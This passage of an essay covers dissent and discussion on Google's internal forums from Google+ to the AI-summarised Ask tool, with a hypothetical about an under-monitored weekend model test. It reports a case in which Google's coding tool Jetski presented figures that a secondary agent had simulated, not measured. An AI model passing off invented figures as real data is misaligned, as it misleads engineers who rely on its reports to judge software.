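According to Kowitt, Page and Brin deliberately encouraged employees to question authority. They wrote in their 2004 letter to investors that Google was not a conventional company and did not intend to become one. Paul Buchheit, the engineer credited with the motto "Don't be evil", told Kowitt that it was meant to make people stop and think about their work. He said any employee could ask whether a project lived up to it.

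Bock gave more practical reasons. He told Knowledge at Wharton that people work harder when they feel trusted and make better decisions when they know what is going on. In SHRM's *HR at Google*, he added that teams that share their work duplicate less of it. Google gave engineers access to almost all of its code on their first day, and it showed employees the presentation that its board had seen. Bock also thought employees had an obligation to make their voices heard. These benefits are plausible, but he was promoting a book about Google's management at the time, and the company used its openness to attract recruits.

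All of this depended on employees keeping what they learned inside the company. Liz Fong-Jones, a former site reliability engineer, told Kowitt that anyone who talked to the press without approval used to be "viewed as a pariah". She was comfortable criticizing Google herself, provided she did it internally. She opposed product leaks partly because they gave management a strong reason to tell employees less. Colleagues' disapproval probably did more to prevent leaks than any technical control could, since so many people could read almost everything.

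Recollections of this period may be too favorable. Cornet was still working at Google when he wrote his first book, and he tells readers he is very fond of the company. In *Goomics, Volume II*, which covers 2015 to 2020, he warns them not to expect an unbiased account. Several of the 32 current and former employees whom Kowitt interviewed contrasted an "Old Google", where they had a voice, with a "New Google", where they didn't. Many people spoke to reporters after losing arguments with management, which gave them a reason to remember the earlier company as more open than it was.

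Management's memories deserve the same caution. In November 2019, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, defended limits on access to documents and claimed that the policy had been the same since the company's early days. Several long-serving employees replied that this didn't match what they remembered. Sundar Pichai, who became chief executive in 2015, told employees at a TGIF meeting that Google had always had confidential projects but that employees had a better chance of hearing about them when the company was smaller. This could partly reconcile the two accounts, since some of what people remember as a policy of openness may have been a result of the company's small size.

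### A dispute over real names

Employees often used the forums to criticize Google's products. In 2012, for example, the engineer Matt Cutts argued in an internal post that products needed to be dependable before they could be "magical". In *Dial tone moments*, Cutts describes the company's internal debates as generally civil and respectful, though sometimes passionate.

A longer dispute concerned Google+. In 2010 Google's leaders feared that Facebook would make the company irrelevant, so they ordered engineers to build a rival social network. They required users to go by their real names. Employees tested the network before the public could join, and Cornet recalls that they clearly disliked this rule.

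Company leaders defended the real-name rule by arguing that people behave better when they aren't anonymous. As evidence, one executive shared screenshots of two comment streams from PicasaWeb, Google's photo-sharing site. Cornet thought the examples looked hand-picked. He dated his cartoon about the episode 18 January 2011, about five months before Google+ opened to the public with the rule still in place.

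Employees had raised the problem early with people who could act on it, but failed to change the policy. Then the public objected too. Inside the company, Fong-Jones led an effort to end the policy, and Kowitt credits her with convincing executives that it would expose the most vulnerable users to trolling and worse. Google abandoned the policy in July 2014, three years after the launch.

Neither Cornet nor Kowitt gives vote counts, so it is unclear how many employees objected or whether the number made a difference. If Kowitt is right, a specific explanation of who would be hurt helped change executives' minds. But by 2014 Google+ had failed to grow as they had hoped, so they had less to lose by giving way. The forums seem to have kept the objection alive until circumstances favoured it. This helped people who joined after July 2014, but not those whom the rule had already exposed, and three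 years would be too long to resolve a doubt about a test that starts within days.

### The Damore memo

In July 2017, engineer James Damore posted a ten-page memo inside Google arguing that biological differences helped explain why so few women worked in the industry and that the company's diversity efforts were discriminatory. The memo caused a furor on the message boards and mailing lists, and employees criticized Damore on Memegen. Wakabayashi reports in *A crisis forces Google to uphold its values* that Pichai's email to staff about the memo reached the press so quickly that people posted memes mocking the leak. Google fired Damore, who sued for discrimination and dropped the lawsuit in 2020.

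Employees on both sides had reason to feel unwelcome. Women at Google had to read, at work and in front of the whole staff, a colleague's argument that biology helped explain why there were so few of them. Employees who agreed with even part of the memo saw its author mocked on a company board and then fired. Morrison and Milliken's example of the employee who dissents and then misses a promotion applies here too. Whether or not Google was right to fire Damore, people who shared some of his views could conclude that they should keep quiet.

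The worst harm came when Damore's sympathizers leaked comments by Fong-Jones, who is a trans woman, and other supporters of diversity to right-wing news sites. Harassment and violent threats followed. Fong-Jones says the group repeatedly asked management for help, but management was unable to stop the abuse. She had warned executives that using real names on Google+ made it easier for strangers to find and attack people. Employees who posted on internal boards under their work usernames faced a similar risk once a colleague leaked their posts.

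Members of the group then themselves broke the taboo on talking to the press. In October 2017 they met Coworker.org, an organization that usually helps low-wage workers, to plan how to organize and get publicity. The following January, Fong-Jones and 14 other current and former employees described the harassment to *Wired*. In an internal post, members of the group distinguished between discussing working conditions, which the law protects, and leaking product information, which they still thought was wrong. Some colleagues didn't accept this. McMillen, the co-creator of Memegen and one of the 15, says he received comments asking why he had aired Google's "dirty laundry".

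Others ignored the distinction. In August 2018, someone relayed what Brin and Pichai were saying at a TGIF to a *New York Times* reporter, who tweeted it during the meeting. One employee stood up and swore at the unknown leaker, and his colleagues applauded. McMillen told Kowitt that this had ruined TGIF forever, because nobody would say anything interesting there again. His prediction may have been too gloomy, but executives who expect the press to hear their answers have good reason to say less, so employees who ask about a risky project learn less about it.

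## Project Maven and Dragonfly: Google's forums in 2018

By the time of the TGIF leak in August 2018, employees had spent months questioning executives about projects that most staff hadn't known existed when the year began. Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, with Google as a subcontractor. Dragonfly was Google's plan for a censored search engine in China. Google gave up both projects. Staff learned of Maven from colleagues about a week before the press reported it, and of Dragonfly from journalists.

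### Maven on the official channels

The Pentagon set up Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron) reports that the software was meant to detect objects in as many as 38 categories. Google signed its contract that September, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The deal ran through ECS Federal, a staffing company, an arrangement that The Intercept (2018) says obscured Google's role from the public.

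Objections inside Google began almost at once. Tarnoff (2018) interviewed one of the protest's organizers, identified by the pseudonym Kim, for *Tech Workers Versus the Pentagon*. Kim says at least a dozen teams knew about the contract by January 2018. Employees from cloud, communications, DeepMind and other groups raised concerns through official channels and with Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud. Kim says the human resources and ethics compliance teams dismissed these concerns. Kowitt confirms that several senior engineers escalated concerns before most of the company knew of the project, but only Kim describes the response.

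The formal route therefore seems to have brought the objection to someone who could act on it, but the project went ahead. Executives may already have expected the objection. According to Boing Boing's *Leaks show that Google expected its modest AI-for-drones business to expand exponentially* (2018), leaked memos show that executives saw a real risk of a staff backlash but accepted it because they expected the business to grow.

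### The post, the letter and the debates

In late February 2018 the objectors described Maven and their concerns on Google's internal social network. Conger and Cameron mention a mailing list instead, so the news may have spread through both. Many colleagues responded to the post. Greene joined the thread to insist that the work was non-offensive, and employees challenged her.

The people who wrote the post then helped draft an open letter to Pichai. According to the Software Ethics Casebook, the letter asked him to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About a hundred people signed on the first night, Kim told Tarnoff, and the total passed a thousand within a day.

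At TGIF that same day, a woman said she had left the Defense Department to avoid this kind of work, and asked what voice employees had besides the question session. Brin replied that being able to ask was itself a voice, and that few companies would allow it. Kim thinks this answer helped the campaign. Another five or six hundred people signed that day, and about a thousand more the next.

*Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported on 4 April that the letter had more than 3,100 signatures, including those of dozens of senior engineers. If Kim's figures are right, about 2,500 of those people had signed within roughly two days. This supports a Google spokesman's complaint that most people signed before the company had a chance to explain (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *The business of war*). But Greene had already given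 her explanation under the original post, and many readers hadn't believed it.

The organizers then made sure that executives faced a Maven question at every TGIF by submitting questions and getting colleagues to vote for them. One group made memes about the project every day. Kim says that Google's leaders began using these memes to gauge how much employees were talking about Maven, which would have let a handful of dedicated people influence their estimate.

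Management responded with more discussion, holding three two-hour meetings that any employee could join, one each for the American, European and Asian offices. An attendee told Gizmodo (2018) that speakers argued for and against Maven. A woman who had worked at Google for thirteen years told the executives that she no longer trusted them, and asked why they hadn't consulted employees. They answered that ethics was hard and that they were drafting principles, but couldn't put the business on hold in the meantime.

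At a town hall in April, Greene said she was sorry that Google had signed the contract before it had ethical principles, and promised that it would take on no similar work until it had them, according to a Defense One report that Fortune (2018) summarizes.

In May, Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven and that nearly 4,000 had signed the letter. Later counts vary. Thubron's *Google isn't backing away from Pentagon AI work, it's doubling down* gives more than 4,600 signatures and at least 13 resignations, while Tarnoff reports nearly 5,000 signatures and "dozens" of resignations.

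On 1 June, Greene told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Kim was surprised, because some organizers had begun to lose heart. Google published its AI Principles on 7 June, according to Neuron Makers' *Weaponization*. The company promised not to build weapons or other technology whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as quoted in SAN's *Some AI companies have ethics, but those ethics might not matter*. People could still argue about whether this wording covered Maven, since labelling objects in a video is at most a step towards a strike. Google also kept working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity. It dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025 and, in 2026, agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful governmental purpose, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*.

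### Why Google let the contract lapse

The forums spread the news of Maven to the whole company and probably produced most of the early signatures. Some people may have read Conger and Cameron's 6 March press report before they signed, but Kowitt dates the first confrontation at TGIF only to March, so the forums' share is hard to estimate more exactly.

Journalists also supplied facts that management hadn't volunteered. On 12 April, Defense One reported that Maven was a pilot for further work between Google and the military. Kim says the article tied Maven to Google's bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion. At the end of May, The Intercept (2018) published emails from the previous September in which Google's defence sales team discussed the Maven deal. The next day, Greene announced the decision not to renew it.

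Google had been drafting its policy since at least early March, and a company would probably need more than a day to decide to give up a Pentagon contract. Still, the timing suggests that publicity mattered near the end. In May, Gizmodo still thought that employee pressure had done little to sway the company. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) reports that Google hoped to head off a rebellion. Academics added to the pressure in May with their own letter, whose signers included Terry Winograd, Page's former PhD adviser.

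A dozen resignations is very few for a company of Google's size. But those who left combined what Hirschman called exit and voice by writing down their reasons, which colleagues collected in an internal document.

Some of the people who objected would also have been hard to replace. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland whose work would have enabled later stages of Maven, quit over it. A few employees refused to interview job candidates, which threatened Google's ability to recruit. Pichai later denied that the protest had decided the matter, saying "We don't run the company by referendum" and that he had listened to the people who actually build AI. If so, a few specialists influenced him more than thousands of signatures did, perhaps because he valued their knowledge or feared losing them. Fortune (2026) reports a view that such protests have since become harder to mount because automation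 is reducing headcounts, which fits the idea that Google needed these employees in 2018.

Google's decision not to renew Maven may have been easier because government contracts bring lower returns than commercial ones, as an opinion piece in C4ISRNET (2018) points out. But Google had expected much more business than this one contract, so it stood to lose more than the contract's value.

Official objections had failed for about five months before the post. Open discussion then led to an apology and a promise of principles in less than two months, but Google dropped the contract only after there had also been resignations, outside criticism and leaks. The forums probably made this wider campaign possible by showing isolated objectors how many colleagues agreed with them, but they seem unlikely to have been enough by themselves.

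The campaign also represented a minority of employees. Even 5,000 signatures would be about 5 percent of the more than 100,000 people employed by Google and its parent company by 2019, and Google maintained that the activists didn't represent the rest. But dissatisfaction extended beyond the activists. In the company's 2018 staff survey, 74 percent of respondents had confidence in Pichai and his team, down 18 percentage points in a year that also included other disputes.

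### Did employees get Maven wrong?

Greene later described the protest as a massive misunderstanding. In an op-ed for *The San Francisco Standard*, which SAN summarizes, she says that Google analysed recorded drone footage for purposes such as finding landmines and helping after disasters. The Pentagon had explicitly ruled out fully automated offensive work. But she says employees spread rumours that Google was letting the military use its AI to choose targets and fire weapons autonomously.

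Nothing made public supports those rumours, but the employees' letter made a different claim. The Washington Times (2018) quotes its signers as objecting to helping with "military surveillance — and potentially lethal outcomes". Software that finds a vehicle or follows a person can help an officer decide on a strike, even if a human makes every decision. Nolan was worried about where the work would lead, and complained that Google was building "several steps toward killer drones".

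There is little public evidence about what Maven did. The defence analyst Paul Scharre told Harshaw (2018) that drones spend most of their time watching, which supports part of Greene's account. Conger and Cameron write that Maven could track people as they came and went, and that the military had reportedly used it against the Islamic State since December 2017. That goes well beyond landmines, but they don't establish that Google had built the software in use. A year later, The Intercept (2019) was still asking what the 38 classes of objects were, and the Pentagon had not released the records.

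Employees also had a reason to doubt Greene's reassurances, because they were hearing about a much smaller project than the one the sales team had in mind. Kim says that management described Maven as a one-off $9 million project with nothing custom-made. In the leaked emails, Google's share was $15 million, and the company expected the business to grow to $250 million. The New Republic's *Big Tech’s Unholy Alliance With the Pentagon* reports that more than ten employees were assigned to build a surveillance system resembling Google Earth. Kim calls the official statements lies, which may go too far, since a sales forecast isn't a contract and $9 million could have described part of the deal.

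Open discussion doesn't seem to have corrected the errors on either side. Greene replied to the rumours in front of everyone, but many employees no longer believed her. After months of debate, Kim still described JEDI, a cloud computing contract, as "basically Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The claim that Maven was a small one-off also persisted through the internal debate until reporters obtained evidence against it.

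Employees had plenty of opportunity to argue in the forums but few facts they could check. None of these accounts mentions Google showing staff its contract. If the contract excluded offensive work as clearly as Greene says, publishing the relevant clause internally in March might have done more to stop the rumours than six hours of meetings. It could also have given employees a specific question to debate, such as whether picking out a person in drone footage counts as offensive work.

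Palantir, a data analysis company, took over Maven after Google left. Greene says the programme expanded under later contractors to include the offensive targeting that Google's contract had excluded. She takes this as evidence that refusing military work only removes the more careful company from the decision. An employee could equally say it confirms the fear about where Maven was heading. The protesters kept Google out of that work, but they may have made the programme less restrained.

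### Dragonfly

Google ran a search engine in China until 2010, when it withdrew after hackers attacked the company. Brin said at the time that he saw "earmarks of totalitarianism" in the country. Some employees regarded the withdrawal as proof that Google took its principles seriously.

In August 2018, The Intercept revealed that Google was working on Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would block information about subjects such as human rights and democracy. Most employees had never heard of it. Google said the project was still confidential because it was exploratory. Some of the people indirectly involved hadn't known what they were working on, so they could hardly have objected earlier. By contrast, when someone first posted about Maven, a dozen teams already knew enough to explain it to the others.

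As many as 1,400 employees soon signed a letter of complaint, according to Fortune (2018). They wrote that they lacked the information they needed to make ethical decisions about their work. The AI Principles were only two months old, and the signers argued that Dragonfly had gone ahead despite them. Employees who didn't know what Google was building could make little use of the principles. The signers asked for more transparency and "a seat at the table".

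Dragonfly was also harder to discuss internally. Staff confronted Brin and Pichai about it at the August TGIF, and because of the leak, the executives were also answering the *New York Times*. Some employees supported a return to China, and an unhurried internal discussion might have given them a better hearing. Pichai instead made his case at a *New York Times* conference later that year. He said that Google's mission was to serve everyone, including people in China, and that Dragonfly was an experiment and nothing was imminent.

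Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist, believes he was the sixth or seventh employee to give Dragonfly as a reason for quitting. He had tried and failed to find out where Google drew the line on censorship and surveillance. In September he wrote to the US Senate committee that was about to question Google's chief privacy officer. He says that as he left, Google told him it could overlook his politics if he wanted to come back, provided he didn't speak to the press.

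By the end of 2018, Google had told everyone working on Dragonfly that it was reassigning them, and it later said it had no plans to launch search in China. Kowitt doesn't establish whether the letter, the resignations or the attention from the press and the Senate led to this outcome. Internal discussion can't have started the process, because the wider staff learned of the project from a journalist. The outcome gave employees who distrusted management a reason to go to reporters. In 2019 Google began to tighten its rules on internal discussion.

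## How Google restricted internal discussion from 2019

In June 2018, Google issued its first explicit rules for the mailing lists and message boards that its 80,000 employees used, 9to5Google reported. Google limited offensive language and personal attacks and warned against trolling. Employees and volunteer moderators could flag a post for the human resources department to review.

Google's first restrictions of 2019 applied to TGIF, its company town hall. Employees had been able to watch recordings for years after a meeting, but by April the recordings disappeared after a few weeks, according to Kantrowitz's *Google Founders Have Skipped All Of The Company's 2019 Town Hall Meetings*. Executives also stopped taking live questions, according to BuzzFeed News' *Google Exec's Internal Email On Its Data Leak Policy Has Rattled Employees*. Deleting recordings may have made leaks harder, but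 it also made it harder to hold executives to their promises, because employees could no longer look up what an executive had said a year earlier. Without live questions, they also couldn't ask follow-up questions on the spot.

In May, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, emailed all staff to remind them that they could lose their jobs for opening "need to know" documents without permission. The policy dated from 2007, and Google had revised it the previous October without emailing anyone about the change. After BuzzFeed News asked about the email, Walker said Google typically dismissed people only for intentional violations that led to leaks, risks to users' privacy or harm to coworkers. But "need to know" documents weren't always labeled, so even a careful employee couldn't be sure which ones to avoid. One employee thought the policy would have made it much harder to organize against Maven.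 That seems right, since the campaign had depended on people reading about a project that wasn't their own.

### The community guidelines of August 2019

On 23 August 2019, Google published new community guidelines for internal discussion. They told employees that their main responsibility was to do the work they were hired for, and that "a raging debate over politics or the latest news story" did not help build community. Engadget described this as a ban on political discussion, while Bloomberg Law's *Google Doesn’t Want Staff Debating Politics at Work Anymore* (2019) described it as discouragement, which is closer to the guidelines' wording.

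Google asked employees to be responsible, helpful and thoughtful, and expected their contributions to be productive. It warned that it would hold them accountable for what they said and that outsiders might attribute their statements to the company. It also urged them to avoid discussions that made colleagues feel they didn't belong, according to Personnel Today's *Google releases strict guidelines on employee communications*.

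Google still allowed employees to criticize the company. *Google Cracks Down on Internal Political Debates* (Morris, 2019) quotes Google's assurance that employees were free to question and debate its activities respectfully. Google added that they should speak with "good information" and avoid false or misleading statements that could undermine trust in its products. Employees could also discuss pay, hours, other working conditions and violations of the law.

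Business Insider's *Google's new community guidelines tell employees not to talk politics* describes how Google planned to enforce the rules. With a new Central Flagging Tool, an employee could report a post with one click as confidential, discriminatory, rude, explicit or spam, or for some other reason. Colleagues wouldn't know who had reported it, but the company would. Each of the thousands of mailing lists already had a main moderator, an employee with another full-time job. Google added a community management team to teach people the rules and help enforce them. It set no fixed penalties and said it would judge each case separately.

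HR Dive reported that a Google spokeswoman attributed the change to "a year of increased incivility on our internal platforms" and said that employees wanted clearer rules. Google also told Business Insider that its old procedures were inadequate for more than 100,000 full-time employees.

The complaints about incivility came from people with very different politics. Kevin Cernekee, a self-described Republican whom Google had fired in 2018, said there was a lot of bullying on the boards. Liz Fong-Jones and other supporters of diversity had been asking management for protection from harassment since 2017. Some employees wanted less argument, and one wrote on an internal board that staff wanted to do their jobs without a new "cycle of outrage every few days".

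Critics suspected that Google was also trying to stop protests. Engadget wrote that people could see the rules as a way to curb outcry over company policy, and Business Insider called this an obvious aim of the "good information" passage. The passage goes further than a civility rule needs to, because a false statement about a product can be polite. Google had a reason to include it, since rumours about Maven had spread through the forums the year before. But a rule against false statements also puts pressure on people who aren't sure of their facts, and most safety concerns start with someone who is unsure.

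Ines could still have posted her doubt about the weekend test under these guidelines, since her message is polite and about work. But if there turned out to be a second monitor, someone could call her post misleading. She could protect herself by asking whether there is one instead of claiming there isn't, but a less confident colleague might say nothing.

### An early test of the moderators

Two months later, employees discovered that Google had hired Miles Taylor, who had been chief of staff to the US homeland security secretary under President Trump. Employees who objected to the administration's immigration policies used Dory to ask about him before an all-staff meeting on 24 October. One question had about 2,000 upvotes when Google deleted it, according to BuzzFeed News. The writer accused Taylor of defending the separation of migrant families and a travel ban on several mostly Muslim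 countries, and asked whether Google had considered the affected communities' psychological safety before hiring him.

Google also deleted a second question. Two people close to the company said management considered both questions personal attacks. Google left other questions about Taylor in place, and employees submitted at least five more, a few of which reached the top ten on the list. The deletions may have drawn more attention to the subject.

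At the meeting, Karan Bhatia, Google's head of global policy, told staff that Taylor had not been involved in family separation. Four days later, BuzzFeed News published emails showing that Taylor had helped shape the secretary's talking points on the detention of migrant children. Employees made memes that cited this report and accused Bhatia of misleading them. Moderators deleted at least two, according to ThePrint's *Google employees claim they are being censored at work*. A software engineer called the deletions censorship. The moderator responsible said Google did not allow memes meant to humiliate coworkers or make the company unwelcoming to them.

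Taylor was a new colleague, and a company has reason to protect him from thousands of people mocking him at work. But the memes also contained evidence about an executive's answer to the whole staff. Bhatia might have replied that writing talking points is different from making policy, and employees could have debated that. If the memes were insulting, the moderator could have asked the employees who made them to repost the evidence without the insults. Outsiders can't judge whether that would have been fair without seeing the deleted memes.

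Employees also objected that month to a new Chrome extension on their work computers. In an internal memo, they claimed that it would report anyone who created a calendar event with more than 10 rooms or 100 participants, which would alert management to attempts to organize. Google said it was only a pop-up reminder to think before filling so many people's calendars. According to one employee, the extension took up most of the October meeting, and Taylor was discussed for about a minute.

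### A monthly TGIF

In October 2019, Pichai admitted that the company was "genuinely struggling" with transparency at its size, Axios' *Google CEO* (2019) reported. The next month he emailed staff that TGIF wasn't working and would become monthly in 2020. The meetings would cover product and business strategy, and employees could ask only about the topics under discussion. GoogleWatchBlog's *Google TGIF* (2019) printed the leaked email in full.

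Pichai gave three reasons. Some people came to hear about products and others wanted answers on different subjects, so the meeting served neither group well. There was "a coordinated effort" to share the conversation outside Google after every meeting. Only about 25 percent of employees watched in a given week, compared with 80 percent a decade earlier. He said staff were more engaged in the meetings of their own office or product area, where people knew each other and understood the context. Google would hold separate town halls on important workplace issues.

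The argument about leaks is the strongest, because executives had known since August 2018 that reporters might hear what they said. The audience figures are less persuasive, because a quarter of more than 100,000 people is still over 25,000, and employees who didn't watch may have benefited from others' questions.

A product-area meeting could be a better place for Ines to ask about monitoring, since more of the audience would understand the question. A monthly company-wide meeting would be of little use to her, because she might wait four weeks for the next one if she missed it, and could ask about the test only if the agenda included model testing. Google lost more by narrowing the subjects than by meeting less often, because the most useful question may be about something executives didn't think to put on the agenda.

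This was a restriction on information, with little bearing on abuse. Pichai didn't mention harassment or incivility among his reasons.

### Limits on documents and four dismissals

On 14 November, Walker argued in Google's daily newsletter that the company had outgrown its policy of letting employees read almost any internal document. He wrote that when Google was smaller, everyone worked on one product and understood how the company made business decisions, but that it couldn't give more than 100,000 people the full context on everything. Gallagher and Bergen (2019) report in *With Transparency Declining at Google, Internal Conflict Is on the Rise* that one engineering manager called the note "arrogant and infantilizing", and that a group of programmers built a tool that let colleagues send Walker an automatic email every time they opened any document.

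Google had a commercial reason for the limits, since it was selling cloud computing to companies that expected it to keep their data and projects confidential. Its executives also wanted to take away tools that they thought activists were using in bad faith. A spokeswoman said that Google wasn't limiting anyone's ability to raise concerns or debate its activities. Employees may still have been free to speak, but they could raise fewer concerns about projects they weren't able to read about.

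On 25 November, Google dismissed four software engineers, including Rebecca Rivers and Laurence Berland. In a memo to staff, its security team accused the four of "clear and repeated violations" of its data security policies. It said they had searched systematically for other employees' work, and opened and distributed business information outside the scope of their jobs. The Los Angeles Times (2019) quotes a further charge that one of them had subscribed to the calendars of people on other teams, and so received emails about those colleagues' one-on-one meetings, medical appointments and family activities without their knowledge.

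The engineers had taken part in an internal campaign against Google's work for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), and said the company was punishing them for activism. Rivers said she had searched the company's intranet, which was open to all staff, for "CBP" and the initials of Google's cloud platform. She denied opening anything labelled "need to know" or sharing documents with anyone who didn't already have access. Berland admitted looking at calendars, but said they weren't private and that he wanted to confirm his suspicion that Google was censoring and spying on activists. He also said the rule he was accused of breaking didn't exist at the time.

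More than 200 people had protested outside Google's San Francisco office the previous Friday to demand that it reinstate Rivers and Berland, who were then on leave, according to Fortune (2019). Bergen and Eidelson (2019) report that the four planned to file complaints of illegal retaliation with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law in private companies. Two months earlier, Google had settled with the board over complaints that it had stifled dissent.

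Rivers and Berland both accepted that they had looked at information from outside their own teams, but they denied that this broke the rules and believed Google had another motive for firing them. The calendar charge is more serious, because people who learned that a colleague was getting notices of their medical appointments had good reason to feel watched. Searching the intranet for a controversial contract is very different. Employees had done it for years, and some called it "internal journalism". Google's memo grouped both kinds of conduct together and didn't name the four employees, so outsiders can't tell how much weight Google gave to each kind.

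After the dismissals, some employees became afraid to open other teams' documents in case Google later disciplined them for it. Google said this fear was unfounded, but employees who had just read about the dismissals had little reason to test that by opening files they might not need. Under the August guidelines, Google wanted them to have good information when they spoke, but looking for it now felt dangerous. Bruce Hahne, a project manager who had joined in 2005, said that some employees who tried to report problems internally couldn't make their information available to colleagues.

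Amy Edmondson, who studies psychological safety, told Gallagher and Bergen that a company with Google's idealistic history needed to explain such changes carefully. Google could have reduced the fear by labelling every restricted document and promising not to punish anyone for opening an unlabelled one. This would have kept secret projects secret while still letting employees look into their concerns in unrestricted documents.

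### Memegen after the disputes over Gaza

After war broke out in Gaza in October 2023, employees argued about it on Memegen, and some downvoted posts they disagreed with. In a memo the following February, Google's moderators called coordinated downvoting a "bullying tactic". They also reported that complaints about employees' posts had risen dramatically in the second half of 2023.

Google then announced that it would remove Memegen's thumbs-down button and the figures showing how popular each meme was. According to WRAL, the company said that employees felt bad when they received downvotes and that the figures made the board too competitive. Employees could still make fun of the company and its policies, as long as they didn't attack individuals or use abusive language. One critic wrote that the changes would kill Memegen, "which is, of course, the point", and more than 8,000 employees liked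 the post.

The case for removing downvotes is good. A downvote gives no reason, so the author learns little from it, and a small group can use downvotes to hide an unpopular view. The group could just as easily hide a safety warning, especially one that might delay a popular product. It is not publicly known whether complaints fell after the change.

In Granovetter's threshold model, one visible vote can be enough to persuade the next person to speak. Popularity figures can also make it harder for a small group to mislead executives with a flood of memes, as the Maven campaigners might have done, because executives can see when thirty memes have only five votes each.

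In May 2026, 404 Media reported how many upvotes individual memes had received, so the counts seem either to have remained or to have been restored.

Several Google employees told Langley that the company also barred staff from making political posts in 2024 (*Googlers poke fun at a policy against making election memes*). Memegen carried a notice that it wasn't a place for personal political opinions. Google said employees had asked for changes to moderation and found political topics distracting. In April of that year, it had dismissed employees who protested over Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

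Before the US election in November 2024, Pichai reminded staff not to conduct political activity on company time. Employees joked about the ban. The day after the vote, a popular post showed a fake newspaper front page announcing that, for the first time in history, nothing had happened all day. In another post, an employee joked that political opinions were allowed only if they came from top executives.

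A ban on arguing about candidates probably deprives Google of little useful information. Moderation is harder when a political question is also about the company's products. The employees who objected to Maven were expressing an opinion about war and also commenting on what their own software might do. Moderators now have to decide which such posts count as work, and a cautious moderator may delete too many.

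### Replacing Dory with an AI summary

In April 2024 Google replaced Dory with Ask, a tool that uses AI to combine several questions into a summary. *Google now uses AI to moderate staff meetings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that employees can still read the original questions but can vote only on the summaries, and that executives respond to the summaries.

Suppose ten engineers submit specific questions about the weekend test that worries Ines. One asks who will read the monitor's alerts between Friday evening and Monday morning. Another asks why the monitor checks only one action in twenty, and a third asks who approved the plan. The tool turns all ten into "How do we make sure that tests of new models have enough oversight?"

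The summary is accurate, but an executive can answer it truthfully by saying that the company takes oversight seriously, reviews its tests and keeps improving the process. To answer the first engineer, he would have had to say who was on duty, which everybody wanted to know, or admit that nobody was.

Merging can also help the engineers. If each of the ten questions gets 60 votes on Dory, all from different people, they all rank below a question about pay with 300. If those people all vote for the summary instead, it gets 600 votes and goes to the top. A subject that only specialists understand may therefore have a better chance of reaching executives through Ask, though in a vaguer form. Google could keep this advantage by having executives answer the summary and then the original question that employees vote the sharpest.

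Several anonymous employees complained that the summaries made their questions less pointed. One thought the purpose was to keep damaging details from a larger audience. A Google spokesperson denied that Ask softened questions, saying it reduced repetition and covered more subjects, and that executives still faced direct questions on tough issues. Fewer than 1 percent of employees had asked a question at TGIF in 2023, and Google said twice as many had been asking and voting since Ask arrived.

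The rise in participation is encouraging, but the complaint was about what executives have to say in reply. Comparing the original questions with the summaries and answers would provide better evidence, but only people inside Google can do that. Ask may also have made less difference than its critics think. One employee said executives had been dodging questions or answering vaguely for years, so sharper questions might not have produced better answers.

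A former employee who joined in 2015 wrote in Big Technology that employees could no longer ask questions that had once been acceptable, and that Google's culture was damaging its products, above all its Gemini AI model. This is plausible, but Google could have made the same mistakes with an open forum. His claim would be much stronger with evidence that someone noticed a fault in Gemini before its release and couldn't raise it.

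### Memes about faulty AI code

Employees still criticized Google's products on Memegen in 2026. While Pichai said publicly that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, employees shared memes about how badly it wrote code. A 404 Media reporter saw dozens of the memes. One employee estimated that colleagues had posted between the high hundreds and thousands over the previous year, with more whenever Google announced a product or its internal coding tool, Jetski, broke down.

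On 14 May, an employee posted a meme with a screenshot of an exchange with Jetski. The employee had asked where the figures in a report came from, and Jetski answered that a secondary AI agent had simulated them instead of taking them from live systems. In the caption, the employee thanked Jetski for a "very useful report". The meme received more than 400 upvotes.

Jetski's invented figures are a safety problem if engineers rely on them to decide whether software is ready for release. Everyone who saw the meme had reason to check where Jetski's numbers came from. But its 400 upvotes don't show how often Jetski invents figures, since people may have voted for it because it was funny. To find the fault, the engineers who maintain Jetski would need the full exchange and the tool's version, which a formal bug report would be more likely to include.

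Another meme, with more than 160 upvotes, contrasted a cheerful programmer who uses AI to make massive changes with the gloomy colleagues who have to review them. One employee told 404 Media that AI had sped up coding but that testing and human review had become bottlenecks. Another employee complained that AI projects took priority over others, including a testing project that the company had cancelled.

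A Google spokesperson told 404 Media that the company encourages engineers to "vigorously test and critique" its internal tools and refines them in response, and that it was critical to keep humans in the loop. But the complaint was that some of those humans, the code reviewers, had too much code to check. Google would have to say how much code each reviewer now handles and how many faults they miss to answer that complaint.

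Employees evidently still felt able to mock an important company project on an internal board, but talking to reporters was riskier. The 404 Media reporter redrew the memes before publishing them because the original images might have helped management identify who had shared them.

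## Meta's Workplace and the limits on what staff may discuss

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, built its own open forum, called Workplace. It was an enterprise social network almost identical to the public version of Facebook, according to Business Report's *This is how Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen took documents from Facebook*. The company also sold Workplace to other businesses until it decided to close the product. Google (2024) told customers that Workplace would become read-only in September 2025 and shut down in June 2026. A former employee told Newton, in *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, that "anyone can post anything about anything at any time", and that some posts were good while others were badly thought out or came from people who knew little about the subject.

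Researchers also shared their work on Workplace. An employee who had built a feature could come across another team's study of the harm it might do, and read colleagues' opinions of the study. Google's engineers could similarly read other teams' design documents, but Facebook's research dealt with harm to the public, so reporters found it far more interesting.

### The Haugen disclosures

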